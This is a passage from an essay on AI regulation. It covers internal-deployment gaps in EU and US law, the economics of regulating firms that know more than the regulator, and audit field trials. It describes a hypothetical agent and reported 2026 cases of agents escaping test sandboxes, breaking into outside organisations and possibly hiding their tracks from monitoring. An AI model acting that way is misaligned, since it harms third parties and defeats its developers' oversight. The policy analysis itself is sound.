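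Kwon and Casper describe a similar choice for models used only inside a company. A law could apply once a system does work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. Those criteria are close to what regulators care about, but regulators would mostly have to take the company's word for whether a system meets them. A limit on the total compute used to run the model would be easier to verify and harder to game, though it might not closely reflect how dangerous the system is.

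### Three gaps around internal deployment

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York laws, and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as they stood in January 2026. They found three gaps that could leave internal deployment without oversight.

California and New York both require a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to release a frontier model or to "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the length of use, or how much the company depends on the results. A company could let 200 engineers use a model for six months and still call it a trial. The federal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer, so its ban on deploying models that don't comply would not apply to a model used only inside the company.

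Another gap comes from applying fixed criteria to systems that keep changing. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large. In California, the company's own framework sets out how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must update their reports when they have reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. In both places, the company makes that judgment. By the time California's quarterly summaries arrive, the system they describe may have changed again.

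The remaining gap is information about models that companies use only internally. The Code requires detailed reports, with test results and descriptions of abilities, only when a company places a model on the market. For an internal model, the AI Office mainly gets the company's general safety framework. Officials could therefore know the company's policy and hear about any serious incident without knowing what its strongest model can do.

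A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction before it demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. But to establish jurisdiction over an internal model, officials need to know how much compute the company used, what the model can do and how employees use it, and they can't demand those facts until they have jurisdiction. Kwon and Casper point out that under the federal bill, a company could run a highly capable internal model for years in breach of its duties, and officials might find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released the model.

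New York partly solves the problem by requiring large developers to register and renew every two years. Officials will then know which companies the law covers, though not which models those companies use internally. California has no register, but this matters less than it might in another industry because frontier developers are few and well known. The circular problem is harder to solve for individual models than for companies, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for basing jurisdiction on a company's spending. An official with jurisdiction over the whole company could ask about all its models without first proving that a particular one exists.

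None of this shows that any company is using the gaps. Kwon and Casper studied legal texts, which can show only what the wording would allow a company to do. Showing that a company took advantage of a rule's wording requires evidence of its conduct, such as Nvidia's modified chips. For internal models, most of that evidence would be in the company's own files.

### A model that never goes on sale

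A hypothetical Californian company, with revenue above $500 million, trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and never sells it. Its engineers, including some in a Dublin office, use the model to write code for the company's AI research. Some weeks later, the company tests the model's hacking skills. An agent built on the model escapes the test environment and breaks into the computers of a software company in France, but nobody is hurt.

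California's law clearly covers the company and the model. Because no outsider gets access to the model, the company needn't publish a report on it, but its framework must deal with the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company may not have to report the break-in, however, because nobody was hurt and the agent may have got in through something left unsecured. If the agent hid its tracks from the company's monitoring, this could count as deceiving its developer, which the company would have to report unless it had designed the test to provoke such behaviour.

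The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out the arguments for and against the Act covering it. He wrote the preprint, which has not yet been reviewed, at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

Several parts of the Act favour coverage. It applies to providers that put AI systems into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for one's "own use in the Union". The Dublin engineers' work seems to fit. The Act also applies to anyone based in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, and to foreign systems whose output someone uses in the EU. Even if only the Californian staff ran the model, sending its results to Dublin might be enough. Pistillo also considers whether a company places a system on the market merely by using it in its own business. The Commission's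 guidelines give a model used for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But he has doubts about this reading, because it would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

The main argument against coverage is that most of these provisions concern AI systems, whereas the duties on systemic risk in Article 55 concern models. The Act applies to a general-purpose model only once its provider places it on the market, and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. Pistillo replies by citing Recital 97 of the Act's preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service. The engineers' coding agent would be such a system. He adds that otherwise the law would cover weaker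 AI systems inside a company but not the most capable ones.

The same recital has an exception that could help the company. It lifts the duties on models when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights aren't affected. Pistillo mentions the exception only in a footnote, but the company's lawyers would probably start there. They would argue that the research code is an internal matter, and the Commission could answer that the code goes into the company's next product. The lawyers could also question how much legal weight the recital has. Pistillo rejects a broad reading of a different recital because a preamble can't override the articles of a law.

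The Act has two exemptions for research. One, in Article 2(6), covers models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from research aimed at products. On his reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that improves the company's training methods. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because some pure science, such as the work at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, is done on a very large scale, and basic AI research may end up in a product. The company's coding model would be hard to describe as purely scientific in any case.

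Article 2(8), which is more important here, exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system into service or places a model on the market. Pistillo thinks this exemption ends when internal use begins. On his reading, the company can't rely on it, because its engineers were already using the model when the test took place. If the company had run the test before anyone started using the model, the exemption would probably apply, although the damage in France would be the same. The company might also argue that it was testing a new variant that nobody had yet used, and officials would need access to its records to check this.

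### The dispute over escaped agents

Similar events happened in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. That October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

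The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, took a similar position on the record. In an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, he argued that the Act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. He and the unnamed official describe the testing phase differently, but for both, whether the Act applies depends on the effect in Europe.

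Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. According to Bot Mutiny, he told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests. He called it a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

Four members of the European Parliament also think the Act leaves out research and testing, but they see this as a flaw to correct. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), a French version of the AFP report, quotes their complaint in September that the gap leaves Europeans at the mercy of "dangerous experiments". They also want rules, which the EU planned and then shelved, that would make AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Their position is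 awkward for the Commission because a company could cite one of the Act's own negotiators in its defence.

The Commission's reading would give Europeans more protection, but it is hard to find in the text. Whether Article 2 applies depends on what a provider does with a model or system, such as selling it or putting it to use, and a provider whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test becomes real-world testing when the agent reaches the open internet. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and an accidental escape does not seem to fit that definition.

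A better argument may be that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, as unnamed people suggest in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from December 2026. Pistillo notes that for models the Act covers, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies throughout the model's life, including its development. If a company was already selling a model when the test went wrong, it would have trouble claiming that the test came before market placement. For a model that never goes on sale, the argument still depends on whether internal use counts as market placement, which is unsettled.

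The Commission interprets the Act as giving it jurisdiction over an escape that affects Europe, but somebody has to tell officials about it. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the summer's incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were therefore relying on the companies to come forward. The Act's scientific panel has since raised the concern that many incidents go unreported, according to Euronews as relayed by Bot Mutiny.

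*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's information requests already cover security practices that come before an escape, including whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. A company that thinks testing is exempt could refuse to answer that part, and Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad reading to lead to the first legal clashes with the companies. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, though a spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission fines either company, that company could ask the Court of Justice to decide whether the exemption for testing still applies once an agent has broken into someone else's computers.

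## What economic theory says about regulating a firm that knows more

Lawmakers could close many of these gaps with more detailed rules if they knew enough about the companies to write them. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1940s, first in arguments about central planning and later in mathematical models of electricity suppliers, telephone companies and firms that cause accidents. The models can show what a regulator would have to know, or be able to do, for a given kind of rule to work, though not whether a particular AI law works.

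### Knowledge that never reaches the regulator

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) makes the strongest case against detailed outside rules, although he was writing about governments that wanted to plan a whole economy. He accepted that a board of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But people also rely on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", and almost everyone has some that nobody else has. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which tramp steamers are about to leave with empty or half-empty holds and filling them.

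A central board can't collect this knowledge as statistics, because compiling statistics means treating different things as the same, and the decision may depend on the differences. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

Suppose a regulator requires every AI developer to report how many alerts its agent monitoring produces each month. The total would count a false alarm that the whole team recognises the same as a strange one that kept an engineer at work until midnight. Officials could ask for finer categories, but the company might have changed its agents by the time the new form arrived, and hiring cleverer officials would not solve this.

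Hayek's argument has a gap when we apply it to safety. He thought that the man on the spot also needs to know how his decision affects everyone else, and that he learns this from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin use less of it without knowing why. This works because they pay for the tin, but nobody charges a developer for most of the risk it imposes on other people. Even a manager with perfect local knowledge would turn down a security measure that costs the developer $10 million and prevents an expected $50 million of harm, if only $5 million of that harm would fall on the developer.

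*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes AI risk as a market failure in which prices leave out the costs that fall on others. Hayek wanted inducements that would lead people to do desirable things without being told to. His argument therefore counts more against detailed orders than against fines or liability for harm. It counts for little against rules that take hardly any local knowledge to write, such as a deadline for reporting stolen model weights.

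### Paying a firm to tell the truth

In the 1980s, economists asked how a regulator could get a firm to use its private knowledge for the public's benefit. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies a monopoly whose costs the regulator can't see. The regulator asks the firm what its costs are and sets the firm's price and subsidy based on the answer. Baron and Myerson worked out the best policy under which the firm doesn't lose money and has nothing to gain by lying.

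Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give a simple version with two possible costs. Suppose a unit costs the firm either $2 or $6 to produce, and only the firm knows which. If the regulator set the price at whatever cost the firm reported, a $2 firm would report $6 and keep an extra $4 on every unit. To prevent this, the regulator offers two contracts. A firm that admits to low costs gets a low price plus a payment at least as large as the profit it could have made by lying. Economists call the resulting profit an information rent.

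The regulator can reduce this rent by making the high-cost contract less attractive. It sets the price in that contract above $6, so customers buy fewer units and a lie brings in less money. Armstrong and Sappington give the best price as:

p = c_H + (φ / (1 − φ)) × (1 − α) × (c_H − c_L)

Here c_H and c_L are the high and low costs, φ is the probability that the firm has low costs, and α is how much the regulator values a dollar of the firm's profit compared with a dollar for consumers. If both costs are equally likely and α is one half, the price is $8. Customers of a firm that really has high costs then pay $2 too much per unit. The regulator accepts this to save money on firms with low costs.

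Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole changed the set-up in 1986 by assuming that the regulator can see the firm's running costs but doesn't know how hard it was to get them down. The regulator again offers a choice of contracts. A firm that can cut costs easily chooses a contract that rewards it for cutting them until further cuts aren't worth the effort, and it earns a rent. The less efficient firm gets a contract that allows higher costs, so that the efficient firm would profit less from imitating it.

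In both models, the firm reveals what it knows by choosing a contract, but this requires payments between the regulator and the firm. Safety regulators don't usually pay AI companies. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, reworked Baron and Myerson's problem without payments and found conditions under which the best policy is a simple price cap that is the same for every firm.

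### A worked example

A simple numerical example shows what can be gained or lost when a regulator adjusts a safety rule to each firm. A firm's safety effort, q, prevents harm worth 10q − q²/2 to society, so each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. Each unit costs the firm θ, which is 2 or 6 with equal probability. Welfare is the benefit to society minus the cost to the firm.

A regulator who knows θ asks for effort up to the point where the cost of one more unit equals its benefit, which happens when 10 − q = θ. The low-cost firm does 8 units, for a welfare of 32, and the high-cost firm does 4, for a welfare of 8, so average welfare is 20.

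A regulator who knows only how likely each cost is can set one rule based on the average cost of 4. Both firms then do 6 units. Welfare is 30 with the low-cost firm and 6 with the high-cost firm, or 18 on average.

The regulator might instead ask each firm for its cost and base the rule on the answer. The high-cost firm tells the truth and does 4 units. But the low-cost firm also claims high costs, because it would then spend 8 on safety instead of 16. Welfare is 24 with the low-cost firm and 8 with the high-cost firm, so the average falls to 16.

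| What the regulator does | Effort at cost 2 | Effort at cost 6 | Average welfare | Average welfare if costs are 1 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows each firm's cost | 8 | 4 | 20 | 22.5 |
| Sets one rule for all | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Believes what firms say | 4 | 4 | 16 | 13.5 |

The uniform rule is wrong for both firms, but it does better than a tailored rule based on unchecked claims. Its loss is larger when the firms differ more. If costs are 1 or 7 instead of 2 or 6, the average cost is the same, but the loss rises from 2 to 4.5. In this example, the loss is half the variance of the firms' costs, so it grows with the square of the spread.

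Because frontier developers do broadly similar work, a uniform rule might serve almost as well as tailored ones at first, though the gap would grow as their technology changed. Tailored rules become more valuable as circumstances vary more, if somebody can check what the firms say. If nobody checks a developer's account of what it can manage, the safety framework it writes for itself may be closer to the table's last row than to its first.

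A lie saves the low-cost firm 8, so the firm tells the truth only if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least 8. The penalty must therefore be at least 32 if the regulator catches one lie in four, and at least 800 if it catches one in a hundred. The same calculation applies to real penalties. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, a company's expected loss from a single false statement is at most $100,000 under California's cap, and up to €60 million under Europe's for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

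In the example, no firm gains by falsely claiming low costs, so the regulator only needs to audit claims of high costs. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) reaches the same result for a regulated monopoly. The regulator audits when the firm reports that its costs will be high, and orders a refund if they turn out lower than the report implied.

Even an unreliable audit can work. Suppose an audit flags 60 per cent of liars but also 40 per cent of honest firms. The regulator could fine a flagged firm 24 and pay an unflagged one 16. On average, an honest high-cost firm would break even and a liar would lose 8, cancelling its gain from lying. Armstrong and Sappington show that this works in general if the firm doesn't mind risk and the regulator can make the rewards and fines as large as it likes. With limited penalties, the low-cost firm may keep some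 of its rent. In practice, regulators have capped fines and rarely pay rewards, so they need audits that are right more often.

The regulator could also charge for the lighter rule. Doing 4 units instead of 8 saves the low-cost firm 8 and the high-cost firm 24. If permission to do 4 units cost 10, only the high-cost firm would pay for it, and average welfare would return to 20 without any audits. But a government seems unlikely to sell permission to be less careful with dangerous AI, and a small firm might be unable to afford the fee. A firm that could leave the country might have to be paid to stay, which brings back the rent in Baron and Myerson's model.

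The example depends on several assumptions:

- The regulator knows how much harm each unit of effort prevents, which costs are possible, and how likely each one is.
- The regulator can measure effort and enforce the rule, and each firm knows its own cost exactly.
- Firms bear none of the harm, care only about money, and have no reputation to protect.
- Each firm decides alone and only once.

A firm that expects to deal with the regulator again has another reason to hide low costs, because officials who learn of them could demand more next year. But a company that cares about safety, or fears losing customers after an accident, has less reason to lie than the example implies.

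### When firms work to the measure

This section has so far assumed that safety effort is a single thing that the regulator can measure. In a real company, it includes running tests, protecting model weights, investigating odd behaviour and listening to worried employees. A regulator can count completed tests much more easily than it can judge the quality of an investigation.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why rewarding only the measured part of a job can do harm. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared they would drop curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

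Their formal argument uses a builder who renovates a house. The builder divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and taking care over details, which she can't. He is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how he divides it. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if he takes no care over details. If she offers a bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on details costs him part of the bonus, so he spends none. The best contract therefore pays a fixed fee with no bonus, even though she can measure the finishing date.

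A fine for late paperwork works like the homeowner's bonus. Suppose a developer's safety team has 1,000 hours a month, and a new law penalises only missing test reports. The team might move 300 hours from open-ended investigation to writing reports. Officials would see more reports and could easily conclude that safety had improved.

This danger depends on how much unmeasured work the company would have done anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder takes some care without a bonus and stops when offered one. If a developer investigated nothing to begin with, a rule on reports would not displace any investigation. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find a stronger case for rewarding a measured task when doing it makes the unmeasured one easier. A legal duty to log every agent's commands might have this effect, since engineers could use the logs to investigate incidents.

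They also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An AI company could have one team prepare the reports the law requires and another look for problems that nobody has thought to measure. But managers could still take staff from the second team when the first fell behind, so the separation would need protection.

Banks have often met a regulatory measure without reducing the risk behind it. Regulators make them hold capital in proportion to their assets, with riskier assets counting for more, and let some banks calculate this risk-weighted total with their own models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes how banks chose assumptions that made their assets look safer. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded by requiring banks to use a total of at least 72.5 per cent of what a standard formula gives. If the formula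 gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes numerical indicators of AI risk and warns that developers would have the same reason to improve the numbers without reducing the risk. It suggests standard tables of factors as a defence. A floor limits how far a company can lower its own estimate, but someone still has to write a sensible standard formula. Bank regulators had long records of loans and defaults, but AI regulators have no comparable records of catastrophic accidents.

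### Making firms pay for harm

Under liability, a government lets victims sue for harm instead of telling companies how to be safe, and the company, which knows its own risks, decides how much care to take. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. The case for liability is stronger the more the company knows that the regulator doesn't, and weaker when the company can't pay or victims are unlikely to sue.

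Full liability would solve the problem in the worked example. If a firm had to pay for all the harm it failed to prevent, the low-cost firm would choose 8 units of effort and the high-cost firm would choose 4. Average welfare would be 20, and no official would need to know either firm's cost.

But if firms expect to pay for only half the harm, the low-cost firm does 6 units and the high-cost firm does none, because even the first unit would cost it more than it saves. Average welfare falls to 15, below the 18 from the uniform rule. With these numbers, liability does better than the uniform rule only if firms expect to pay for more than about 69 per cent of the harm.

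Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works this out more generally. In his model, firms differ in how much harm they could do, and the regulator knows only the distribution of that harm, not where any one firm falls in it. The regulator therefore sets a single standard, which suits a firm with average risk but is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones. Under liability, a firm acts as though the harm equalled the smaller of the actual harm and its assets, multiplied by the chance of a lawsuit. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets could cause $500 billion of damage and had a one in two chance of being successfully sued. It would take only as much care as if the damage were $50 billion, a tenth of the real figure.

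Lawyers and economists call a firm "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell notes that this is often true even of large firms. Being judgment-proof seriously weakens the case for liability in the accidents that worry AI regulators most, because those accidents could cost more than any company owns. Some harm would also be hard to trace to one model, or would be spread across so many people that few would have reason to sue. If liability has very little effect, regulation alone is best in Shavell's model.

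Between these extremes, liability and regulation work better together. Suppose firms in the worked example expect to pay for half the harm, and the regulator also requires at least 4 units of effort. The low-cost firm does 6 because of liability, and the high-cost firm does 4 because of the rule. Average welfare is 19, higher than under either method alone. The required minimum is also lower than the 6 units the regulator would demand without liability. Shavell proves that this holds generally, as long as liability still leads some firms to do more than the minimum. For AI, this supports combining a modest set of compulsory measures with liability, if courts can make developers pay a reasonable share of the harm.

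Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something that firms don't. If companies underestimate a danger, liability leads them to take too little care, but a regulator can raise the standard for all of them. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a foreign government has become much better at stealing model weights. The developer still knows more about its own computers, so neither side has all the relevant information.

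Compulsory insurance could restore some of the pressure on a company that can't pay for the harm it causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such a "judgment-proof" company wouldn't buy enough insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. If the law makes it buy cover, and the insurer charges more for riskier conduct, the company pays for expected harm year by year through its premiums. Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that firms take advantage of being judgment-proof and that compulsory insurance can help.

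The insurer then faces the regulator's problem of finding out how risky the company is. Tomei and colleagues, who favour insurance as one way of governing AI, acknowledge that opaque models make vulnerabilities hard to assess. They add that many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from many industries at once. An insurer has good reason to look closely, because it could lose money if it misjudges the risk. But it has limited assets and would normally limit its cover, so the largest losses could remain uninsured.

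### Recent models of AI companies

Since 2025, researchers have built economic models specifically about AI. Several examine how companies respond to one another, which the worked example leaves out.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI companies that race for a prize and share the danger if something goes wrong. Each company divides its computing power between research, customers and safety. When a rule makes every company devote 25 per cent to safety, the companies stop serving customers and put the other 75 per cent into research, up from 50 per cent. The risk still falls, to 53.6 per cent, but less than it would if the companies hadn't sped up. In separate calculations where safety work becomes more productive, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain.

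The paper applies this to the safety audits in the White House accord of September 2026. An auditor could confirm that every company was doing the agreed safety work and miss that they were all moving faster. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, companies can't choose their own level of safety. If they could, they would move computing power from customers to safety. The percentages therefore apply to a hypothetical industry, but the underlying concern is reasonable.

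Two other economic models include both the company that makes a general-purpose AI model and the businesses that adapt it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a regulator sets minimum safety levels, backed by strict penalties, for the developer, the specialist business that adapts its model, or both. A weak minimum for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. One possible explanation is that the developer can do less safety work once the law obliges the specialist to make up the difference.

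*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about requirements on the final product. In its model, these requirements don't reduce safety spending by the businesses that must meet them, and they can lead the original developer to spend more, although under other conditions they might have a negative effect. Without regulation, companies in the model spend a different amount on safety from what would be best for the industry as a whole. The regulator can raise spending by fining companies for accidents or subsidizing safety work. But the model assumes that the regulator already has a well-designed audit with large enough fines, which is one of the hardest things to arrange in practice.

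Models of auditing depend on assumptions about what the auditor knows. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models a game between an auditor and a company over machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. Closer audits catch more violations but cost more, and the company weighs a possible fine against the damage that unlearning does to its model. The paper assumes that the auditor knows a key characteristic of the model and the share of data the company has to remove. It suggests that officials could learn these from registers under the EU's AI Act and from investigations under European data protection law. That may be realistic for deletion requests, but officials could not learn from any register how well a developer controls its internal agents.

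*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an auditor who doesn't know the truth and must use costly audits and penalties to encourage honest reports. The auditor can set a different audit probability for each kind of report and adjust those probabilities to the overall pattern of reports, for example by auditing more often when surprisingly many firms claim high costs. The model assumes so many firms that no single one affects the pattern. But the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so each company's report would noticeably change the pattern, and the companies could work out how to influence it.

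*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) examines which rules could work when companies have private information and the evidence about their models is uncertain. It finds that regulators could base such rules on "testing by betting", a statistical method that measures the evidence against a claim by how much someone would win by betting against it. The method makes good use of test results, but regulators would still need tests that reflect the danger they care about.

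### The numbers nobody has

Armstrong and Sappington point out that the theory of optimal regulation assumes a regulator who understands the structure of the problem and knows precisely how limited its own information is. In the worked example, the regulator didn't know whether a firm's cost was 2 or 6, but it knew that those were the only possibilities and that they were equally likely. No AI regulator knows the full set of possibilities or how likely each one is.

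The best policy depends on numbers that economic theory doesn't supply, and the companies hold much of the information needed to estimate them. A regulator choosing between liability and a uniform rule needs to know what share of the harm companies would pay for, and in the example the better choice changes at about 69 per cent. If the chance of catching a lie is one in forty instead of one in four, the penalty has to be ten times as large. To judge whether paperwork displaces useful safety work, officials need to know how much of that work the company would do without a rule.

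Some of the figures are easier to estimate than others. Field evidence from other industries can show how often auditors catch false reports and whether it matters who pays them. Officials with access to several AI developers could compare how much the same precaution costs each one. Estimating how much harm an extra month of testing prevents would be much harder when the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened.

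## Trials and statistics on inspection, audit and self-written rules

Researchers have measured how often auditors file false reports and what inspections achieve, but in factories, workplaces and banks rather than AI companies. In three of the best studies, some plants or workplaces were chosen at random for extra scrutiny, so any later difference between them and those not chosen probably came from the scrutiny. Two more studies rely on rules that reached some firms or loans before others, which leaves more room for other explanations.

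### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state's regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator take away its licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

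Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. They drew 233 of them by lot and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
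- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of those plants without warning the auditors.

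Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles from their boilers, but the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the repeat readings. They seem to have written down numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

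The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and they reported higher pollution when someone other than the plant assigned and paid them. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the drop.

About six months after the last audits, pollution readings at the plants in the new system were also lower than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. At plants whose waste water got no further treatment, one common measure of water pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A drop of 0.21 standard deviations there would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which would leave the average plant far over the limit. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

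Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, perhaps because only they had much to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in more than 70 per cent of cases when it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also inflated the estimated fall, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings.

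They estimate that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they describe these figures as far from definitive. They can't say which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. One clue is that reported pollution at these plants jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay.

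The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeated the readings might start colluding with the auditors. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the pollution board also approved the changes and had staff on the study team. A less willing agency might run the same scheme badly.

### Where inspectors go

Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors to factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested whether more inspections would help. They doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to go. The sample was 960 plants, according to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials.

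The plants complied only slightly more, although an official who judged the programme by its paperwork would have called it a success. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that plants in the inspected group were more than twice as likely to be visited, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards.

The likely explanation is that inspectors already knew roughly which plants polluted most. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group.

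To compare the two ways of choosing plants to inspect, the researchers built a mathematical model of the regulator and the plants from records of their dealings. In the model, inspections that the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The trial had no group of plants that got extra inspections of the regulator's own choosing, so this figure comes from a simulation and depends on how well the model describes what officials and plants would have done.

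The regulator in Gujarat had poor information, and the model suggests that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Inspectors can have local knowledge, as can the people inside businesses whom Hayek wrote about. Their knowledge in Gujarat was patchy, but using it to decide where to inspect seems to have worked better than choosing at random.

In California, however, random inspections reduced worker injuries. Inspectors usually go where there has been an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit tend to be unusually dangerous. That makes it hard to tell what inspections achieve, and *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary statistical comparisons can be highly inaccurate. But California's workplace safety agency also chooses some workplaces at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker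 injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have picked but didn't.

Levine (2012) presented the results to a congressional committee that June. The inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no loss of jobs, wages or sales, and no harm to firms' survival. Each firm had a single plant, as Harvard's summary for managers notes, so the study is less informative about a company with offices in several countries.

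The Californian and Indian results can be reconciled, because random inspection can improve safety and still be a poor use of an experienced inspector's time. The Californian study measured the effect of inspecting a workplace that would otherwise have missed that inspection. The Indian trial added random visits to a system that already concentrated on the worst offenders, so the extra visits mostly went to plants where officials expected less trouble and rarely imposed heavy penalties.

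### Plans that companies write themselves

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Each plant had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures. This is called management-based regulation, and Europe and California mostly rely on it for frontier AI.

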